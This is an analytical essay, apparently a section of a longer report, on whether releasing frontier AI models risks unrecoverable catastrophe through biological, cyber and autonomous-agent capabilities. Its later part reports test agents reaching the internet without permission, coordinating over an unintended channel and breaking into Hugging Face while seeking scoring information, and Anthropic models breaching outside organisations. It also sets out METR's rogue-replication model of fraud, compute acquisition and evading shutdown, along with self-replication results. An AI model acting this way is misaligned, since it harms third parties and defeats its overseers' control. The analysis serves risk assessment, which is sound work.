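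One of Anthropic's exercises shows why the decision was close. The company paired six biologists with doctorates with people skilled in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than every pair with one. Independent graders estimated that work of this kind would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few for the ranking to mean much by itself, and a plan on paper may fail in a field. But the result bears directly on CB-2, which concerns models substituting for expertise that only a few people have.

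In November 2026 Anthropic again decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the system card. He quotes the finding that no team's report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The 72.5 days for Mythos 5 came from a different task, so the figures don't show a decline. The model also misjudged how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that this testing will give advance warning of the model that does cross it.

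Few people have direct access to these abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable, is the same underlying model with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. In June, however, Anthropic conceded that a sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this.

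For a critical try, help for experts matters more than help for novices. The novice trials concern known techniques, and no known disease has come close to killing everyone. Creating an unprecedented pathogen would require original research, which is where Anthropic found its models to be weak. Predicting how long that weakness will last is much harder than determining whether a model can explain a published method.

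### People who would use it

Many more people are already able to start an epidemic than would try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, models attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. Righetti's central estimate is that about 89,000 people could do this today. If AI systems became good coaches for both laboratory work and planning, and nobody took precautions, the number would rise to about 981,000. He assumes that in any year only about three in ten million of the able people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try, and an even smaller share of those without.

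Righetti based these rates on past cases, comparisons with other kinds of violence and expert judgement, because there have been too few biological attacks to estimate the rates by counting them. Such attacks may be rare because other weapons suit attackers better. A gun or a bomb is cheap and harms people nearby at once. A contagious disease is slow, may die out, and may kill the attackers' own supporters. Much the same is true of states. A commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay on extinction-level pathogens, observes that biological weapons have always appealed as a cheap and deniable way to kill one's enemies. A weapon that kills everyone is useless for this, except perhaps as a threat.

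The argument works well for attackers with a political goal. But some of the rarity may come from the difficulty of the work, in which case it will fade as AI makes the work easier. The argument also hardly applies to somebody who wants to kill everyone, because guns and bombs don't suit that purpose. Another commenter on the essay gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that apparently never killed anybody with its biological weapons. Its history is some reassurance that such groups lack the ability to kill this way, but very little that they lack the intent.

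Technology may also affect how many people form such an intention. The first commenter argues that the internet has made it easier to be drawn into extreme beliefs, to pursue an obscure obsession without interruption and to find someone who shares it, and guesses that it has at least quadrupled the danger. The commenter's point was partly that nobody thinks this would have justified shutting down the internet. But if the guess is anywhere near right, technology that helps people act on such an intention can also lead more people to form one, and an agreeable chatbot could do both. The chatbot could also talk a user out of the idea or bring the conversation to somebody's attention.

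Developers do sometimes notice suspicious use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The scientists' aims are unclear from this wording, since the same knowledge can serve vaccine research. The case does suggest that watching only for lone amateurs would miss some users who warrant attention.

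Few people want to cause a catastrophe, which makes one much less likely in any given year but doesn't rule it out. If one person in many millions has that intent, the risk is low when a few thousand people have the ability, but higher when millions do. Accidents need no hostile intent, though a laboratory would have to be making something extremely dangerous for one to be catastrophic.

### Making an outbreak take off

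An attacker who produced a pathogen would still have to start an epidemic with it. Righetti puts the chance that an attack "takes off" at about 20%, with a range from 10% to 40%. His central estimate for an attack that does take off is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Even the top of that range is below the excess deaths from COVID-19 in its first two years. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his report, and their overall medians were broadly similar to his, though everyone was very uncertain.

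These estimates mostly concern viruses similar to existing ones. Righetti's expected harm is several times greater in a scenario where AI also helps to discover dangerous new ones. There are early signs that AI can contribute to biological design. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models helped to design viruses, 16 of which infected and killed bacteria. As RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out, those viruses do not infect people, and a bacterium in a dish is a far easier target than a population with immune systems and hospitals.

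RAND's researchers recommend several layers of defence, not all of which have to work. Hindustan Times summarises these as restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. It also reports that Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff are to work on new medicines and vaccines and on preventing misuse. But new institutions take time to become useful, and a response needs more than money. A commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* thinks the United States is less ready for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, because people trust the public health authorities less and budgets have shrunk.

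Poor preparation can turn an outbreak into a catastrophe that kills tens or hundreds of millions of people. The outcome would be unrecoverable only if the response failed everywhere and kept failing.

### Whether the loss could be permanent

The essay makes the clearest case for a future biological threshold of this kind. Its author grants that even a highly skilled malicious scientist in 2026 could not make an airborne pathogen that killed everybody, because nobody has the necessary understanding. The author expects humanity to gain that understanding within about a century at the ordinary pace of science. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, the scientist could have it by 2036.

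On this argument, a developer can't avoid the problem by making its models refuse to help with weapons. If AI speeds up biology in general, people will learn what they need from the published science, and the author thinks the field can't advance while everyone stays ignorant of just the dangerous parts. Faster progress also shortens the time between leading scientists seeing a danger coming and many people being able to produce it. The author concludes that only an AI system in control of more or less everything could remove the risk completely. Biology would be most dangerous in the period between AI that can accelerate research and AI that controls the world. Shortening that period would reduce the biological risk but leave less time to make the controlling system safe.

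The weak point is the author's claim that the balance between attack and defence doesn't matter here. The author argues that once people understand enough biology, they will be able to make an extinction-level pathogen, however good the defences are. But whether a pathogen is extinction-level depends on the defences. A disease that would kill everyone in 2026 might be manageable in 2036 if buildings filtered their air, laboratories spotted new infections in sewage within days and factories could produce a treatment within weeks. A century of progress in a decade would presumably include a century of medical progress. One reply likewise objects that the author assumes biological research will speed up but the means of managing it won't. Another suggests that people could steer AI towards monitoring and defence, which might gain them a good deal of time.

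Defences may still come too late, because an attacker needs only one pathogen that works, whereas a treatment has to pass trials and reach billions of people, some of whom will refuse it. The commenter who compared the internet with AI expects defenders to win in cybersecurity for fairly basic reasons, but says that what we know about biology is much less encouraging. The commenter also rejects the essay's starting point, and guesses that for decades a state with something like 100 million dollars has been able to engineer a world-ending pathogen. If that were true, humanity would already have been relying on restraint, and AI would mainly increase the number of people who have to exercise it.

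Outsiders struggle to judge such claims because people who know the details have good reasons to keep quiet. One reply to the essay calls something in it untrue but declines to publish the explanation. Such secrecy can explain why the public evidence is thin, but it can't substitute for evidence. David Thorstad, a philosopher and prominent sceptic about these risks, argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that people who predict extinction from engineered pandemics have the burden of proof and have not met it. To kill everyone, a pathogen would need an extraordinary combination of properties, and it would have to defeat public health measures and reach people in the most isolated places on Earth.

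In the 2025 RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues tried to describe how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. They could neither show that AI would definitely be an extinction threat in any of these cases nor rule it out. For pathogens, the main obstacle to extinction was that people are numerous, widely scattered and able to adapt. Some would isolate themselves and survive the first wave, so whoever wanted extinction would have to keep finding and killing them. They concluded that to cause extinction, an AI system would need to have it as its aim, act through machines in the physical world, deceive people, and keep running without human maintenance.

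A system that met these requirements would be well on its way to being able to take over the world, which is a problem for the idea of a separate biological threshold. If pathogens can cause extinction only when a capable agent remains to deal with the survivors, an unrecoverable biological disaster depends on autonomous agency, and an attempt to cause one would come at about the same time as an attempt at takeover. The biological threshold would come early only if a pathogen could cause extinction by itself.

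Mirror life is the most serious candidate for an organism that could cause unrecoverable harm. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems and natural predators might largely fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through the environment. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves, could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

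This warning answers part of the objection about isolated survivors. People on a remote island can avoid an infected traveller, but they can't easily avoid something that lives in soil and water and attacks their crops. A commenter on the essay calls the usual focus on pathogens "a little myopic" for this reason, and thinks people would have to defend practically the entire ecosystem. Mirror life also doesn't require a terrorist, since a careless or overconfident laboratory would be enough. However, the warning covers a substantial fraction of species, not all of them, and some people might survive in sealed shelters. Mirror bacteria also don't exist, and the scientists were describing outcomes they could not rule out. AI might speed up the research, but for now creating the bacteria would take a large, expert scientific effort that governments and funders can monitor and refuse to fund.

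### Mass death and extinction

The claim that an epidemic could be unrecoverable is by far the weakest part of the argument, because the evidence for it consists of arguments about organisms nobody has made. The other parts have better support. There is reasonable evidence that AI helps people with biology, and that evidence is getting stronger. A few people have wanted to kill on an enormous scale, and epidemics spread without anyone's help.

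There is also a large gap between mass death and extinction. Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths is about one person in 3,200, and the top of his range is one in 800. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. It is unclear whether so few could rebuild, particularly if they were scattered and the disease was still spreading. They would have books and tools that the few million people alive before farming lacked, but they might have lost touch with one another and with anyone who knew how to use the tools.

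A model that enabled every biology student to reproduce a known virus would make terrible epidemics more common, but it would not make any of them unsurvivable for humanity. If Hong and colleagues had found a tenfold benefit instead of a 1.4-fold one, there would be far more reason to fear bioterrorism but only slightly more reason to fear extinction. Extinction risk depends on abilities at or beyond CB-2, where Anthropic is least sure of its judgements.

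For a model at CB-1, the chance that a failure would be unrecoverable seems very small, so releasing one hardly counts as a critical try. Its release would still call for caution, because a failure could kill a few million people. With a model that could do original research on dangerous organisms, nobody could be confident that a failure would leave survivors able to recover. There might also be no clear moment at which to be careful. If the essay is right about the general progress of science, the ability could arrive through thousands of harmless-looking discoveries, many of them made with models that had refused every dangerous request.

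## Cyber as a threshold already crossed and survived

OpenAI has said that one of its models reached its highest level for cyber, but no developer has yet said so for biology. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company began to release the model two days later, and by early December no catastrophe had followed. Either the failure that OpenAI feared would have been recoverable without its precautions, or those precautions have worked so far. The difference matters because precautions can lapse and other developers may not take them.

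### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical

OpenAI had already said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule this out. Part of its later evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But many of those flaws may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one problem on which Astra failed to exploit the flaw that the testers gave it, then got in using a different flaw it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had recently become public. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

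More direct evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and a widely used operating system. The experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. On the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

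Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest class. The company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

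A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. One browser and one operating system are too few to meet the first criterion, so OpenAI may have applied the label a little early, which is safer than applying it late. Better evidence that Astra meets the second criterion came from the British government in December.

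### How OpenAI staged access

OpenAI's restrictions began before the release. In July its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation during a test. Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. It also encrypted Astra's files and set up monitoring that could alert staff to stop the model's work.

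OpenAI released Astra broadly, but ordinary users got a version with the full cyber safeguards. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber work, the Daybreak Blue version fully completed only 3.5% of requests.

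These safeguards can fail. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of the time, so the separate monitoring systems would have had to catch the rest. OpenAI also concedes that a user could assemble an attack from steps that each look harmless, spread across several sessions or accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that strict safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that in November the company released a version for authorised researchers, trained to attack only targets they had permission to test.

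The public has never had free use of the abilities that led OpenAI to call Astra Critical. People have survived the model's release with safeguards, which is weaker evidence than surviving a world where anyone can run a similar model without them.

### What simulated attacks measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first looking around the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

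By May, a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never properly tried the industrial part.

AISI also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. It measures task length by the time a human expert would need, and tracks the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which multiplies the length by almost 6 in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate implied.

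The exact figures are uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models solve nearly all of those. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which makes results comparable but understates what the models can do. The trend does not depend on any single model, though, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out.

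A bigger problem is that the early ranges left out obstacles that real attackers can face. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planned way through. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI told the models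 what to achieve but not how, and they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. This is close to the second way of reaching OpenAI's Critical level.

The test still had important gaps. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and none of the cloud services that most real organisations use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake in the setup that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

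### Attacks since September

Real attackers have been using AI in less impressive ways. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cites an NCSC finding that AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September 2026. The attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew about. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and gave the attackers nothing that an ordinary criminal couldn't have had before.

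On 26 November, staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected a cyberattack and took some services offline as a precaution. The department found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal information (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI had enabled the attack, but did not explain whether it had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Nobody has publicly linked the attack to Astra.

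The department restored its main online benefits platform after six days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026), while some other services were still down. Pension and benefit payments continued throughout, and people could still use the phone lines and local offices. The attack was a serious nuisance for people who depend on those services, but the department could work around the broken part while repairing it.

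### Why people can usually repair the damage

Computers are much easier to repair than people. An engineer can disconnect an infected machine, erase it and reinstall its software from a clean copy, but a doctor can't do that for a patient. Once somebody has fixed a flaw in a program, everyone who runs it can install the fix, often within hours. An organisation that keeps copies of its data where attackers can't reach them can restore the data that attackers destroy.

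NotPetya, widely regarded as the most destructive cyberattack so far, struck in June 2017. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The hackers put malware into the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread around the world in hours, scrambling computers so thoroughly that victims could not recover their data by paying. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, about one part in 8,000 of the world's economic output that year. Even without AI, the attack reached the lower of the two damage figures that Karnofsky proposed for a tripwire.

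Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost most of its network. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. In the meantime, they kept about 80% of the company's trade moving by hand. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that some employees worked on the rebuild for close to two months. The malware had wiped nearly every copy of the directory of the network's users and their permissions. By luck, one copy survived in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected the machine before the malware could reach it.

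An attack worse than NotPetya is easy to imagine. One of the three catastrophic scenarios OpenAI used to plan Astra's safeguards is an attack that spreads by itself through a widely deployed system. If it exploited several unknown flaws, such an attack could reach far more machines than NotPetya did, and it might reach the backups too. But the people who know how to rebuild would still be alive, and most of the hardware would still work. OpenAI's other two scenarios are the disruption of critical infrastructure and a break-in to the international financial system with losses of many billions of dollars. People could recover from any of these disasters unless something else went wrong as well.

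Defenders can also use the same models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it withheld the model from general release and started Project Glasswing, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as an initiative of more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. The Decoder reports that partners also received the newer version. In an AISI experiment, a model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data on a shared system. Finding it cost less than £150, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

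Early access is only valuable while attackers lack anything comparable. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If they were right, Anthropic's partners had an exclusive lead only until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Open-weight models will matter more, since anyone can remove their safeguards. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that British officials think open-weight models may match the Zero Energy results in 2027. If so, defenders will have had between four and sixteen months from Astra's release to find and fix the flaws it can find. That may be enough for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but it is much too short for a water company with twenty-year-old control equipment. The NCSC advises taking such systems offline.

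### Power, water and equipment that takes years to replace

A wiped computer can be running again in an afternoon, but physical equipment destroyed by a cyberattack takes longer to repair or replace. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands. Large power transformers are a particular worry because manufacturers build them to order, and utilities have recently had to wait two years or more for one. An attacker who destroyed many of them at once could leave a region short of electricity for years.

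The known attacks on power grids have been much milder. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. The attackers had not destroyed the heavy equipment, and Ukraine's grid was old enough for people to run it manually. More modern grids might be harder to restore by hand.

The most alarming estimates of the harm from a long blackout come from people worried about electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can damage electronics, produced by nuclear explosions high above the ground. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on the subject, told Congress in 2008 that if the country lost its infrastructure, perhaps 30 million Americans, a tenth of the population, could survive in a basically rural economy. He admitted that nobody had any experience of such a loss. The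 Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could black out several states but probably not the whole country.

Even on Graham's figures, humanity could recover from a national catastrophe. To prevent recovery, the blackout would have to reach practically every grid in the world and last until people had lost the ability to rebuild any of them. Grids in different countries run on different equipment, so an attacker would have to succeed many separate times. Around 700 million people have no electricity today. Many of them would suffer if trade and fertiliser supplies collapsed, but they already know how to live without a grid.

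Losing water would kill people sooner than losing power. However, water systems are mostly local, and the United States alone has around 150,000 public ones, so an attacker would find it hard to disable them all at once. People can also boil water, dig wells and bring supplies in by lorry, though not easily in a city of ten million. Disease is the most plausible way for the damage to spread further, but ordinary waterborne diseases like cholera are treatable. If dirty water set off an epidemic that nobody could ever contain, the outcome might be unrecoverable, but the reason would then be the organism. Hardly anyone seems to argue that losing water could by itself end humanity.

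The same goes for equipment that takes years to replace. If attackers wrecked the few factories that make advanced chips, the world would be poorer and AI development would slow for years. People would still have the older factories and the knowledge to build new ones. The loss would become permanent only if a wider collapse also destroyed that knowledge.

### Interference with nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the most serious exception, because a cyberattack lasting a few minutes might start a war that nobody could undo. A hacker would not need to launch anything, because a false warning could prompt a real launch. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got onto the live system. Officers recognised the mistake within minutes by checking with the radar and satellite stations, which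 had detected nothing. An attacker who falsified both the screens and the sensors could defeat that check.

James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, described a less obvious danger in his 2018 article "Escalation through Entanglement". Countries use some of the same satellites and communication systems for nuclear and conventional forces. If one side interfered with these systems during a conventional war, the other might think a nuclear strike was coming. Spying could lead to the same mistake, because a country that finds an intruder in its warning system cannot easily tell spying from sabotage.

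This seems unlikely in any given year, because people still have to decide to launch and governments keep the most sensitive systems apart from the internet. Until 2019, the US Air Force used floppy disks, which nobody could hack from abroad, in a system for sending orders to its missile forces. But governments are now replacing such equipment with modern software, and isolation makes a break-in harder, not impossible. A country in a crisis also has less time to check a warning.

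A nuclear war would then have to become unrecoverable, and even quite pessimistic researchers do not predict this. Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that soot from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people, but more than a billion would survive. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. Vermeer, who led the RAND study of extinction risks, wrote in 2025 that even if an AI system set off every warhead in the world, it would most likely not kill everyone. The chance that a particular AI model both contributes to such a war and makes it unrecoverable must be much smaller than Ord's figure, which covers every cause of nuclear war over a century.

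### Whether cyber alone is enough

Cyberattacks alone probably can't create a critical try. In each exception, severe damage becomes unrecoverable only after a further event outside the computers, such as a nuclear war or an irreversible worldwide collapse. Ord's table of existential risks has no separate entry for cyberattacks, which seem to belong among his risk factors instead.

A developer deciding whether to release a model should count every disaster the model makes more likely, whatever we call it. That includes a civilisation-ending war started by a hacked warning system, even though nuclear warheads would do the killing. But whether we class such a war as a cyber or a nuclear risk affects where people should look for safety. Giving leaders more time to decide would do a lot to prevent a mistaken launch, whether the false alarm came from a hacker or a faulty chip, while patching browsers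 faster would do little.

An attack that does not stop is a harder case for the sceptical view. NotPetya struck once, and the attackers did not come back to wipe Maersk's new servers while staff were installing them. An AI agent that kept copies of itself on thousands of machines, and kept finding new flaws, might break systems as fast as people repaired them. People could still rebuild on isolated machines, but slowly, and perhaps without the power and communications they would need. Besides finding flaws, the agent would have to keep itself running and hidden for months while large numbers of people tried to remove it. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber does not measure whether a model can do that.

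## Autonomous agency and the approach to takeover ability

A model can gain some of the abilities that make up autonomous agency without gaining the others. Some models already act beyond what anyone authorised, although they still depend on their developer's computers. A model that could copy itself onto other machines might do nothing to stop people from deleting the copies. A model that never left its developer's data centre could still do most of the research needed to build a stronger successor. People could recover from some of these failures much more easily than from others.

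### Acting without permission

The best-documented failure so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, on computers it meant to isolate from the internet. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reviewed the incident in August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not meant them to use, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

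The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test. Fortune (2026) describes them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR thought the agents mainly wanted information about how the scoring worked. Neither explanation involves a plan to escape or gain power. This is reassuring about the agents' motives, but it also means a large unauthorised attack did not require an unusual motive.

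According to OpenAI's published chronology, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. The staff took it offline, fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of these signs.

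The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity inside its systems. Staff investigating the activity connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, told the company and began to contain the agents. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model or closely related models, but it later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

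The agents reached the internet in July, and eleven days passed before the alert that led to their discovery. The last known version stopped ten days after that. Counting from May, people had nearly two months to intervene. Even so, they could reverse most of the damage. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could switch them off, and Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and rebuild the affected machines. Private data may be impossible to recover once it has left, but the loss was minor.

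Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own and at least three months after the earliest tests, which took place in April. The damage was again limited, and the models had again acted on computers whose owners had never agreed to take part.

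OpenAI points out that it had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour. This is a fair point about the risk to customers, but it is less reassuring about the risk at research laboratories, which have the most capable models first. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed the models' alignment as much as its own security. If that is right, better containment in the next test would address only part of the problem.

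### How rogue replication would work

OpenAI could end the July incident because it controlled the computers its agents ran on. Rogue replication would remove that control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for agents that copy themselves, acquire computing power and evade shutdown, forming a population that keeps running without anyone's permission. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) is the best-known account of how this could happen.

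The account begins with a capable model getting out of its developer's control. A thief might steal the weights, the developer might publish them, or the model might copy itself to outside computers. Agents using the model then start to operate with no human in charge.

Next, the agents need an income. METR considered email fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. It estimated that agents with a 5% share of this fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

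The agents would spend the money on computing power to run more copies of themselves. Sellers might refuse to deal with customers who are not legal persons, but METR doubted that basic identity checks would stop a competent agent for long. It also noted that agents could use the graphics chips in ordinary gaming computers, which it estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models.

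Finally, the agents would have to avoid being shut down. They could spread across many small groups of computers and hide who was operating them. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these groups hidden. It found no decisive barrier at any step that would prevent the agents from growing to a very large population.

The assumption about income is probably the easiest to question. Banks and companies would respond to a sudden wave of fraud, and existing criminals would compete for the same victims. But if the agents did make $100 million a year, they could keep roughly 6,000 to 11,000 high-end AI chips running all year, since renting one costs about one or two dollars an hour. Each chip could run one or more copies of a small model. That would be a serious criminal enterprise, but tiny compared with the AI industry, which uses millions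 of such chips.

Governments also have more control over computing power than over fraud. They can't prevent every scam, but they can require firms that rent out large numbers of chips to identify their customers. Small machines with eight chips are much harder to track, and there are a great many of them. It therefore seems plausible that people would fail to find every copy, but that the copies would be limited to a small share of the world's chips. That share might fall over time if sellers saw rogue agents operating and became more careful.

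Somebody would also have to organise the response. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across everybody's computers. The organisation that first deploys an agent can limit its spending and the number of copies beforehand, but those limits are of little use once the agent has escaped them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior US officials advising the president. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, so that they could shape an international response. Hugging Face and OpenAI took several days to work out that they were investigating the same incident, although they were cooperating and had good records.

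### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for separate parts of this process. The institute tested models on 11 simplified tasks covering four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping the copy running. One task was to pass a financial service's identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these tasks less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

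The institute nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. A moderate chance of failure at each stage makes overall success much less likely. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time if it could not retry. The models were also better at getting money and computing power than at the later stages. The institute saw no model try to replicate itself without prompting.

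In May 2026, Palisade Research reported the first test in which a model broke into another computer and set up a complete working copy of itself there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model tested succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, the same model spread across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after a single initial instruction.

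The researchers also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it complied. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in about seven months.

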